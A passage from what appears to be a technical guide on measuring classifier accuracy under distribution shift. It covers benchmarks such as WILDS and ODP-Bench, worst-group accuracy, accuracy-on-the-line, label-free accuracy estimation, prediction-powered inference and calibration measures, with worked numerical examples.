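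The WILDS gaps are also not typical of natural shifts, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews from new users, because accuracy barely fell. Averaging the WILDS gaps would probably overestimate the drop from an unknown shift.

Benchmarks for tabular data, such as hospital or census records, use the same design with a state, hospital or year as the domain, as when the employment model was tested in West Virginia and Maryland. The columns need checking as well as the rows, because that model had no education variable and the hospitals in the readmission study had extracted one variable differently. A benchmark whose columns have already been cleaned would not reveal either problem.

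The scores published in 2019 and 2020 come from networks that few people would now deploy, but the datasets are still in use. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 29 shifted datasets, among them ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and six from WILDS, and supplies 1,444 trained models. Evaluators should run the classifier they are evaluating on the benchmark, because the published gap was measured on a different model.

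### Worst-group accuracy

An average gives each group a weight equal to its share of the test cases. If a group makes up 2% of the cases, its accuracy can fall from 95% to 50% while the average falls by only 0.9 points. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. If A(g) is the accuracy in group g and w(g) is the group's share, then

overall accuracy = Σ w(g) A(g) ≥ min A(g).

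If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy on any mixture of those groups can't fall below worst-group accuracy. The screening classifier was least accurate for people with another chronic illness, at 86.5%. At the new hospital, its accuracy for that group fell to 84.5%, so 86.5% was no longer a guaranteed minimum for overall accuracy.

On CivilComments, standard training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on the worst group. Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0% with a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. This was still 22 points below the average under standard training.

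Feng and colleagues found a similar spread in 2026. MMDFND, an existing detector, averaged 88.65% accuracy on Weibo21, but its accuracy ranged from 75.00% on science to 97.37% on military news. An editor planning to use it on science stories would learn little from the average.

Some of that spread may be due to chance. The percentages for MMDFND and EGMD fit whole-number counts in every domain, such as 21 correct out of 28 for science and 37 out of 38 for military news, so the test sets were probably that small. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 28 runs from about 57% to 87%. If MMDFND's true accuracy on science were 88.65%, it would still score 75% or less on 28 articles about 3% of the time. A score that low is more likely to turn up somewhere among nine domains than in any one of them, so the lowest score tends to underestimate the true accuracy in its domain.

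Feng and colleagues also built a larger dataset, with 1,282 to 1,627 articles per domain, on which MMDFND's accuracy ranged only from 89.74% to 93.40%. They attribute much of the disparity between domains to unequal amounts of training data. Larger test sets would also have narrowed the range, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### Accuracy on the line

Another question is whether a better test score means better accuracy after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many datasets the points fell close to a line.

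The line is straightest after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share a of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW. Changing the network, its settings, the length of training or the amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line.

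Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such a line. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a classifier gets an image of difficulty t right with probability Φ(s − t), its accuracy on the whole set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Its transformed accuracy is then a straight-line function of s on the old set, and another on the new set. Eliminating s gives

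Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), with 1 for the old set and 2 for the new.

Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5. Then u is 1 and v is −0.354. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the old set drops to 82.3% on the new one, and a classifier with 80% drops to 68.7%. The better classifier loses fewer points, even though the new images are harder by the same amount for both.

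### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use such a line to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fit it to models with no special robustness training and call the shifted accuracy that it predicts β. The effective robustness of a classifier f is its distance above the line,

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy − β(test accuracy).

They describe two hypothetical classifiers. Under a shift, A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and B's falls from 90% to 76%. The line from the previous example predicts 68.7% for A and 82.3% for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.3 points and B's is −6.3. Whatever A's developers did to it would be worth studying.

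B would still be slightly more accurate after the shift, so a user choosing between them on overall accuracy should prefer B. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with some robustness treatment minus that of the same model without it. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks show why both measures are needed. On a set of similar video frames, these models were less sensitive to the shift, with effective robustness averaging +6.7 points, but they were generally less accurate. For one standard network, the treatment lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

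In 2020, training on much more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. This is only just distinguishable from zero, because an accuracy near 80% measured on 10,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.8 points.

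### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues themselves report exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on tissue from the new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. For small images with added random noise, R² was only 0.44. Models that start from weights learned on another dataset, as most now do, may follow a different line or none. For the sensor classifiers in mines, ranking on a random split also did not predict ranking in deployment.

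Higher test accuracy can even go with lower deployment accuracy when classifiers use a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the test data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose the colour of a sample tube matches the diagnosis 95% of the time in the test data and 50% of the time in deployment, while the patient's symptoms give the right answer 90% of the time in both. A classifier that goes by the tube for a random share w of its cases and by symptoms for the rest scores 90 + 5w percent on the test and 90 − 40w percent in deployment, so it loses eight points in deployment for each point it gains on the test.

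Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of classifiers if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose one clinic's records systematically mislabel 8% of the test cases. A classifier that is always right scores 92% on this test, and one that has learned to copy the clinic's mistakes scores 100%. If the deployment labels are correct, the first classifier scores 100% and the second 92%. Random label errors are less harmful. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are flipped at random, true accuracies of 90% and 95% appear as 82% and 86%, so the better classifier still ranks first.

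A rising line may also hide a group for which deployment accuracy falls as test accuracy rises. For example, a second classifier might improve on the first from 85% to 90% on the test. In deployment, its accuracy might be higher for nine-tenths of the people, at 86% instead of 80%, but lower for the others, at 50% instead of 70%. Overall deployment accuracy would still rise from 79% to 82.4%, so the result would look like support for the line on a plot of overall accuracy.

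Miller and colleagues have a partial answer to these objections. They prove an approximate line for two bell-shaped classes with the same spread σ in each of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, then moves the centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random axis. If a linear classifier does not depend on that axis, then with probability at least 1 − δ

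| Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.004 for 100,000 dimensions, which is negligible. For a table with 100 columns it is 0.14, enough to lower the expected accuracy from 84% to 81%. The shift in tube colour violates the theorem's main assumption because it affects the feature that the classifier has learned to use.

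The theory predicts a line if the shift leaves the pattern of correlations between pixels unchanged. Random noise changes that pattern, which may explain why it was an exception. When Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same correlations as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They could only partly explain the Camelyon17 results. Many of its tissue images come from the same slide, which makes the test set effectively smaller and the scores noisier. Stronger data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images, reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it.

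Pooling does not explain every linear trend. On FMoW, Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy in the worst region, and R² was still 0.984. This is good evidence that the trend holds across those regions, but it could still reverse in unlabelled groups.

A high R² is also less useful than it looks for choosing between classifiers with similar accuracy. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and almost any sensible relation will look tight over a range that wide. The model that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth came first. An evaluator deciding between classifiers at 94% and 95% should test both on labelled deployment cases. Accuracy can also be predicted without labels, for example from the agreement between several models, but Yu and colleagues found that such predictors do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail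 on natural shifts.

### Matching the benchmark to the inventory

A published benchmark is useful if its shift resembles one on the evaluator's list. Camelyon17 is relevant to a tumour classifier that will move to a new hospital, but not to a blood test. If no published dataset fits, the evaluator can copy the design of an existing benchmark. For the screening classifier, the inventory leads to these tests.

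| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Share of people with the disease | Recalculate precision from the true and false positive rates; no new dataset is necessary |
| Other chronic illnesses | Natural shift: compare error rates by patient group at hospitals left out of training |
| New reagent | Synthetic shift: alter the readings, then check the result on samples measured with both reagents |
| Earlier or later screening | Natural shift: train on earlier years and test on the latest |
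| Diagnostic criteria | Repeated collection: have doctors label the same people again under the rival criterion |

The evaluator then needs to know whether the classifier was trained on any of the benchmark's test items. Many classifiers start from a model trained on a very large collection of web data, which may include public test sets. If a classifier was trained on 20% of the test items and gets 99% of those right, but only 75% of the others, its score is 79.8%, but the useful figure is 75%. If the training data are open, the evaluator can search for exact and near duplicates of the test items and report accuracy without them. If the training data are closed, it is safer to test on cases that were collected after training ended or were never published.

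Training data can also contain a benchmark's conditions without containing its items. A model trained on photographs from around the world may do well on FMoW because its training data already included the benchmark's "new" regions. That is an advantage if the model will be deployed in those regions, but its score is not evidence about conditions missing from both the training data and the benchmark.

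The report should give the accuracy for each condition with the number of cases and an interval, followed by any average. At 90% accuracy, an interval with a half-width of 3 points requires about 384 independent cases per condition. If errors are correlated between cases, the same precision requires more cases. Suppose a test has 10,000 tissue images, 200 from each of 50 slides, and errors on the same slide have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times as large as for independent images. The test is therefore only as precise as one with about 480 independent images, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is 1.4 points instead of 0.3.

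The confidence interval should also reflect the variation relevant to the claim. The shifted test set of Camelyon17 has 85,054 images, all from one hospital. If the images were independent, the interval would have a half-width of 0.3 points at 70% accuracy. Yet when Koh and colleagues repeated the training, accuracy at that hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. Even a perfect measurement at one hospital would not show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. To estimate that variation, an evaluator has to test at several hospitals and treat each hospital as one observation.

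## Estimating deployment accuracy with few labels or none

The hospitals in a benchmark are only proxies for the one that will use the classifier. Once that hospital starts screening, it can supply unlabelled inputs from deployment. An evaluator can combine these with the labelled test data to estimate accuracy, but only by assuming that some part of the data distribution is the same in both. Covariate shift and label shift are precise assumptions, and each gives a formula for estimating accuracy. Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence or on agreement between models, and their assumptions are harder to check. An evaluator who has labels for a random sample of deployment inputs doesn't need any of these assumptions.

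### Reweighting the test data under covariate shift

Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the classifier gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise. Under covariate shift q(y | x) = p(y | x), so the error rate in deployment is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) p(y | x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p(x) p(y | x) (q(x)/p(x)) ℓ(x, y) = E_p[w(x) ℓ(x, y)],

where the sums run over all inputs and labels and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. The evaluator averages the errors on the test data, but counts each case w(x) times. As Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, every input that occurs in deployment must also occur in the test distribution. No weight can make up for a kind of patient whom the test never included.

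In the screening example, people with another chronic illness made up 20% of the test data and 30% of the new hospital's patients. Their weight is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and everyone else's is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Weighting the old error rates gives an estimate of 6.5%, as in the earlier breakdown, but the true error rate was 7.8%. The estimate was too low because the error rates within the groups had also risen, which cannot happen under covariate shift on this one variable.

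With many input variables, the evaluator has to estimate the weights, and can do so by training a domain classifier on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability d of coming from deployment, the weight is d/(1 − d). Large weights are therefore sensitive to small errors in d. Raising d from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the weight, from 99 to 199.

Large weights also waste data. If the errors have the same variance σ² at every weight, the weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ/Σwᵢ has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average would have the same variance with

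n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

cases, which is the effective sample size. For 1,000 test cases with the weights 1.5 and 0.875, it is 941, so the reweighting costs almost nothing.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the 1,000 test cases and 50% of deployment. Its ten members each have a weight of 50, the other 990 cases each have a weight of about 0.5, and n_eff is about 40. Each mistake among the ten adds 5 points to the estimated error. If the classifier misclassifies 20% of this group and 5% of the others, its deployment error is 12.5%, but the estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points. About 11% of the time, the test will include no mistakes from the group. The estimate is then about 2.5%, and the evaluator can't tell from the weighted data that it is too low.

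Capping the weights at 10 raises n_eff to 287 but lowers the average estimate from 12.5% to 7.5%. The evaluator would do better to label more people from the group.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the classifier keeps its true and false positive rates, and only the share of positives π changes. Let q on its own stand for the share of deployment cases that the classifier flags. Solving the earlier formula for this share, q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, gives

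π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

The screening classifier flags 5.85% of people in deployment. The estimated share with the disease is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the true share. This gives an accuracy of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.95% and a precision of 0.009/0.0585 ≈ 15%. These estimates use no labels from deployment.

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies sampling error. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points for the flagged share and 0.28 points for π, so the 95% interval for π runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Reducing the standard error of π to 0.1 points would take about 76,000 people. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.3, the division would multiply the error by five. The estimate is negative when the classifier flags fewer than 5% of the sample, which would happen in about 18% of samples of 500 people. These figures assume that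 TPR and FPR are known exactly, an assumption that the likelihood methods in a later section drop.

For several classes, let K be the confusion matrix, whose entry K_jl is the probability that the classifier predicts class j when the true class is l. If the vector q_f holds the share of deployment cases in each predicted class and π the share in each true class, then

q_f = Kπ, so π = K⁻¹q_f,

and the deployment accuracy is Σ π_l K_ll. The evaluator estimates K from the labelled test data and q_f from the unlabelled deployment data. If the classifier gives the same mix of predictions for two different classes, the matrix has no inverse and the method cannot separate them. A class with few test cases also causes trouble, because its column of K is then poorly known.

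In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used this correction to count plankton in images from an underwater camera. They had 421,238 labelled images from 2013, more than most evaluators have, and treated 329,832 from 2014 as unlabelled. The main change between the years was how common plankton were relative to other organic matter. The corrected interval contained the true 2014 count, but a count taken directly from the classifier's output missed it.

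### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

The two corrections can give different answers from the same data. Suppose an evaluator of the screening classifier sees only whether it flagged each person, and the flagged share falls from 13.5% in the test data to 5.85% in deployment. Under label shift, 1% of people are sick and the precision is 15%. Under covariate shift, flagged and unflagged people are each as likely to be sick as before, so the precision is still 67%, 5% of people are sick and the accuracy is 97.0%. Both assumptions fit the test labels and the deployment inputs exactly.

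Recording more about each person would not necessarily help, because covariate shift allows any change in how often inputs occur. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves in which covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. An evaluator has to choose between the two assumptions on other grounds, such as whether the disease causes the symptoms.

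If concept shift is also possible, unlabelled inputs cannot determine accuracy. Suppose two worlds, A and B, have the same labelled test data and the same deployment inputs, but every deployment label in B is the opposite of the one in A. If the classifier is right about every deployment case in A, it is wrong about every one in B. An estimation method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same accuracy estimate, a. Its error is 1 − a in A and a in B. These errors add up to 1, so the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

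The argument also works for milder shifts. If the labels differ between the two worlds in 10% of cases, and the accuracy is 95% in one and 85% in the other, any estimate is at least 5 points off in one of them. Garg and colleagues prove a general version: without restrictions on the classifier, the data and assumptions determine its accuracy only if together they leave a single possible q(y | x). Someone who knew q(y | x) could build the best possible classifier for deployment, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding that classifier.

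### Average thresholded confidence

Many methods nevertheless predict accuracy without specifying the kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proposed one of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the classifier's confidence, measured, for example, by the probability it assigns to its predicted class.

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled test data. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right.
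2. Find the threshold t that the same number of test cases exceed. Here 900 cases might have a confidence above 0.72.
3. Count the deployment cases above t. If 8,100 of 10,000 exceed 0.72, the predicted accuracy is 81%.

The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The difference between the predicted and the true accuracy is

P(confidence above t, answer wrong) − P(confidence below t, answer right).

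The evaluator chose t so that the two terms are equal on the test data. If 60 of the 900 confident answers were wrong, then 60 of the 100 others were right. The method assumes the terms stay equal in deployment. When a shift produces many confident mistakes, the first term grows and the prediction is too high.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four other methods. Two use the classifier's average confidence in deployment, one reweights the test errors using the classifier's confidence in place of the full input, and one uses the disagreement between two trained models. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy for ATC, reweighting and disagreement, after the researchers rescaled the confidences to fit the test data.

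| Dataset and shift | Reweighting by confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW, new years and regions | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, same kinds of object | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet objects into 26 broad classes. In its harder version, the deployment images show kinds of objects absent from training. ATC was still the best method there, but its average error of 18 points is too large for almost any release decision. ATC provably works in a simple model where only the reliability of a spurious feature changes. In the same model, it overestimates accuracy if the useful feature covers a narrower range in deployment.

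### Agreement between models

The disagreement method needs two copies of the classifier, trained on the same data with different random settings. The evaluator runs both on the deployment inputs and takes the share on which they disagree as the predicted error rate. If they differ on 1,200 of 10,000 inputs, the predicted error rate is 12%.

Consider an input for which a share r of training runs would choose class 1 and the rest class 0. Two runs disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). If class 1 is also the true label with probability r, one run is wrong with probability r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r, which also equals 2r(1 − r). The method therefore assumes that the split among training runs matches the real chance of each label. This assumption can fail because copies of a classifier learn from the same data and often share mistakes. If 90% of runs choose class 1 but it is correct only 60% of the time,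 two runs disagree 18% of the time, while each is wrong 42% of the time on average.

A variant called agreement-on-the-line uses many models. The evaluator measures how often each pair of models agrees on the test data and in deployment, applies the probit transform to these rates, and fits a line across the pairs. The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line. If the fit is Φ⁻¹(deployment) = 0.9 Φ⁻¹(test) − 0.3, a classifier with 90% test accuracy has a predicted deployment accuracy of 80%. The method can work only where accuracy follows a line, which it did not on Camelyon17.

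### How the predictors compare

ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tests ten of them on 29 shifted datasets, but omits one method on the two text datasets because that method needs altered copies of each input. On each dataset, every method tested scores between 30 and 120 trained models, generally of several designs. ODP-Bench then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. ODP-Bench counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

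| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement-on-the-line | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Ill women only, in chest X-rays | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

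The best of these methods do a little better on natural shifts than the overall verdict of failure suggests. ATC and agreement-on-the-line each exceeded 0.7 on 16 of the 25 datasets left after excluding the four with synthetic corruptions. But the failures include the two medical datasets in the table, where agreement ranked the better models lower.

Yu and colleagues suggest that spurious features explain the worst results. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, most blond people in the training data are women, and standard models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The researchers also applied five of the methods to a different dataset, one class of images at a time, so that the subpopulations had no strong spurious feature. The correlations for ATC were then between 0.74 and 0.88. Because the dataset was different, this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.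 Small test sets may also have played a part. The CelebA test group has 180 images, so at 50% accuracy each model's "true" score has a standard error of 3.7 points. This noise would pull a correlation towards zero, but it would not produce the values near −0.9 that two of the methods had on that group.

A high rank correlation is useful for choosing among models, but it is little help in judging the accuracy of any one of them. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1. An evaluator deciding whether to approve a single classifier needs to know the size of the method's error, which Garg and colleagues report in their comparison, and needs it measured under a similar shift.

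### Raising an alarm

Monitoring a classifier doesn't require a full estimate of its accuracy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes alarms for classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs, and the same alarms work for a fixed classifier. When labels arrive, the monitor computes a lower bound on the average error so far and raises an alarm if it exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however often the hospital checks.

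Without labels, they use low confidence as a substitute for error. The true error rate equals the share of cases with low confidence, minus the unconfident right answers, plus the confident wrong ones. They assume that the unconfident right answers in deployment are no more frequent than they were in the test data, plus the confident wrong answers in deployment. It follows that

error in deployment ≥ share with low confidence − share of unconfident right answers in the test data.

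If 20% of deployment cases have low confidence, and correct low-confidence answers are no more common than the 4% seen in the test data, the error rate is at least 16%. The assumption about correct answers is weaker than the one behind ATC, which would predict an error rate of exactly 20%, but it gives only a lower bound. If the classifier makes new mistakes with high confidence, the bound still holds but stays low, so the hospital gets no warning.

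### Adding a few labels

Labeling a modest random sample of deployment data avoids all of these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 0.80, then 200 labels give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, reduces this error by adding many automatic grades.

Let cᵢ be 1 if the classifier was right on case i according to an expert, and 0 otherwise. Let gᵢ be an automatic guess at the same thing. It could come from a second classifier, from the classifier's own confidence or from a language model, whose errors as a grader a later section takes up. The evaluator has grades for N cases and expert labels for n others, which the automatic grader has also graded. The estimate is

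(average of g over the N cases) − (average of g − c over the n labelled cases).

The second average measures the grader's bias and removes it. The standard error is

√( σ²(g − c)/n + σ²(g)/N ),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose there are 10,000 automatic grades and the grader is wrong in 10% of cases, half of them too generous and half too strict. Then σ²(g − c) is 0.10 and σ²(g) is 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.0005 + 0.000016) = 0.023, the same as with 310 expert labels alone. If all the grader's mistakes were instead wrong answers marked correct, the automatic grades alone would give an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of only 0.3 points. Comparing the automatic grades with the 200 expert labels would reveal the ten-point bias, which could then be subtracted from the estimate.

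A poor grader can make the estimate worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the automatic grades in both averages by a factor λ. The best value is

λ = Cov(c, g) / ((1 + n/N) σ²(g)),

which the evaluator can estimate from the data. If the grades are unrelated to the truth, λ is close to zero and only the expert labels count. The table continues the example, with errors that are equally often generous and strict.

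| Grader's error rate | Standard error, 200 labels alone | With grades, λ = 1 | With grades, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

In large samples, using the best λ is never worse than using the labels alone, but with very few labels, the estimate of λ is itself uncertain.

A more accurate classifier requires a more accurate grader. With λ = 1 and balanced mistakes, the grades help only if the grader's error rate is below about a(1 − a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. This limit is 16% when the classifier is 80% accurate, but less than 5% when it is 95% accurate.

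The share of labels saved varies widely across real tasks. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with an automatic classifier's help and 449 without it. For a question about income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653, only 16% fewer. In these tasks, treating the automatic predictions as true labels gave intervals that did not contain the true value.

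The method assumes that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the automatically graded ones. Labels from the original hospital would measure the grader's mistakes there, which may differ from its mistakes in deployment. If the difference is a covariate shift with known weights, the evaluator can reweight the old data in both averages, though large weights cause the same problem as before.

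### Which cases to label first

The evaluator should first collect the labels that would reveal a wrong assumption. In the screening example, label shift implied a precision of 15% and covariate shift a precision of 67%. Having a doctor examine twenty randomly chosen flagged people would be enough to tell the two apart, since about 3 would be sick under label shift and about 13 under covariate shift.

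Labeling flagged people is also the better way to estimate precision. Labeling 100 of them gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Labeling a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole population would give a larger standard error, 4.7 points, because only about 59 of them would be flagged.

To estimate overall accuracy, the evaluator can group cases by the classifier's confidence and label a larger share of the cases where it is unsure. The most efficient number of labels for a group is proportional to its share of all cases times √(a(1 − a)), where a is the group's accuracy. Suppose the classifier is confident about 80% of cases and 95% accurate on them, and unsure about the other 20% and 60% accurate on those. Of 200 labels, 128 should go to the confident group and 72 to the unsure group. Weighting each group's measured accuracy by its share of all cases gives an estimate with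 a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample.

The weighting is essential because an evaluator who labelled only the unsure cases would report an accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 88%. Every case also needs some chance of selection, or the evaluator will never find the confident mistakes that cause the label-free methods to fail.

Missed cases are the hardest to estimate. Of 10,000 people in deployment, the classifier leaves 9,415 unflagged, and only 10 of these are sick. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about one of the 10. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 500 unflagged people with the highest scores include about 5 of them. The evaluator could label those 500 and a random 500 of the other 8,915, giving each person in the random sample a weight of about 18. About three times in four, the random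 sample will contain no sick people, and the estimate will be 5 missed cases. If it contains one, the estimate will be 23. Labelling the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged people instead would find about 7 of the 10. This would give the health authority a firm minimum for the number of missed cases, but a useful upper limit would require labels for thousands of people with low scores.

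## Checking predicted probabilities and prediction sets under shift

An evaluator choosing which cases to label only needs sick people to score higher than healthy ones. But a doctor can correctly tell a patient that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of disease only if about 80 of every 100 people with that score are sick. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies in this way. It can lose calibration in deployment even if it ranks people as well as before.

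### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration, the evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by the classifier's confidence in its predicted class and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the N cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

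The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how cases are binned. Suppose half the cases in one bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin into these two halves would reveal a gap of 10 points in each.

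Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces a gap when a bin holds few cases. If the true accuracy is 80%, the gap for a perfectly calibrated classifier averages about 7 percentage points with 20 cases and 0.7 with 2,000. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore warn that ECE is sensitive to small test sets. An evaluator's sample from deployment is often small.

ECE can also be small when the predicted probabilities for a rare class are seriously wrong. Suppose the screening classifier gives flagged people a 67% chance of disease and everyone else a 1.2% chance, which are the disease frequencies in the test data. In deployment, where 1% of people are sick, the true frequencies are 15% and 0.1%. The probability for flagged people is wrong by 51 points, but they make up only 5.85% of the population, so the ECE is 4 points.

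The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome,

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²,

where pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for case i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

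Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score also reward a classifier for telling cases apart, which ECE does not. Predicting a 10% chance of disease for everyone in the test data gives an ECE of zero, because 10% of them have the disease, but it doesn't help identify who has it. The Brier score for these predictions is 0.180, worse than the screening classifier's 0.080.

A Brier score is hard to compare between populations, however, because rare outcomes are easier to predict.

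| Probabilities | Brier score, test data | Brier score, deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The population's own disease rate for everyone | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| The classifier's original 67% and 1.2% | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| The classifier's probabilities, corrected to 15% and 0.1% | – | 0.017 |

The original probabilities score better in deployment than in the test, although they are now badly wrong. Comparing them with the disease rate reveals the problem, because predicting a 1% chance of disease for everyone would score better.

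In practice, the Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the case adds 1.96 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 0.9999, the figures are 2.00 and 9.2. A few cases can therefore dominate the log loss, and a single probability of zero for the true class makes it infinite.

For the screening classifier, an evaluator should report the Brier score beside the score from predicting the disease rate for everyone, and add the log loss if very confident mistakes would be dangerous. A table of predicted and observed frequencies, with the number of people in each row, would show the doctor where the probabilities are wrong. Average confidence minus accuracy is also useful because it is positive when the classifier is overconfident. ECE is mainly useful for comparison with published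 results, and the evaluator should report the number and type of bins with it.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended as the simplest method it tested and often the most effective. A network produces a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class. It normally converts these into probabilities with the softmax formula, and temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant T first:

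pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases the network did not train on. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by T. A confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. If T is 2, the odds fall to the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, and the confidence drops to 0.875.

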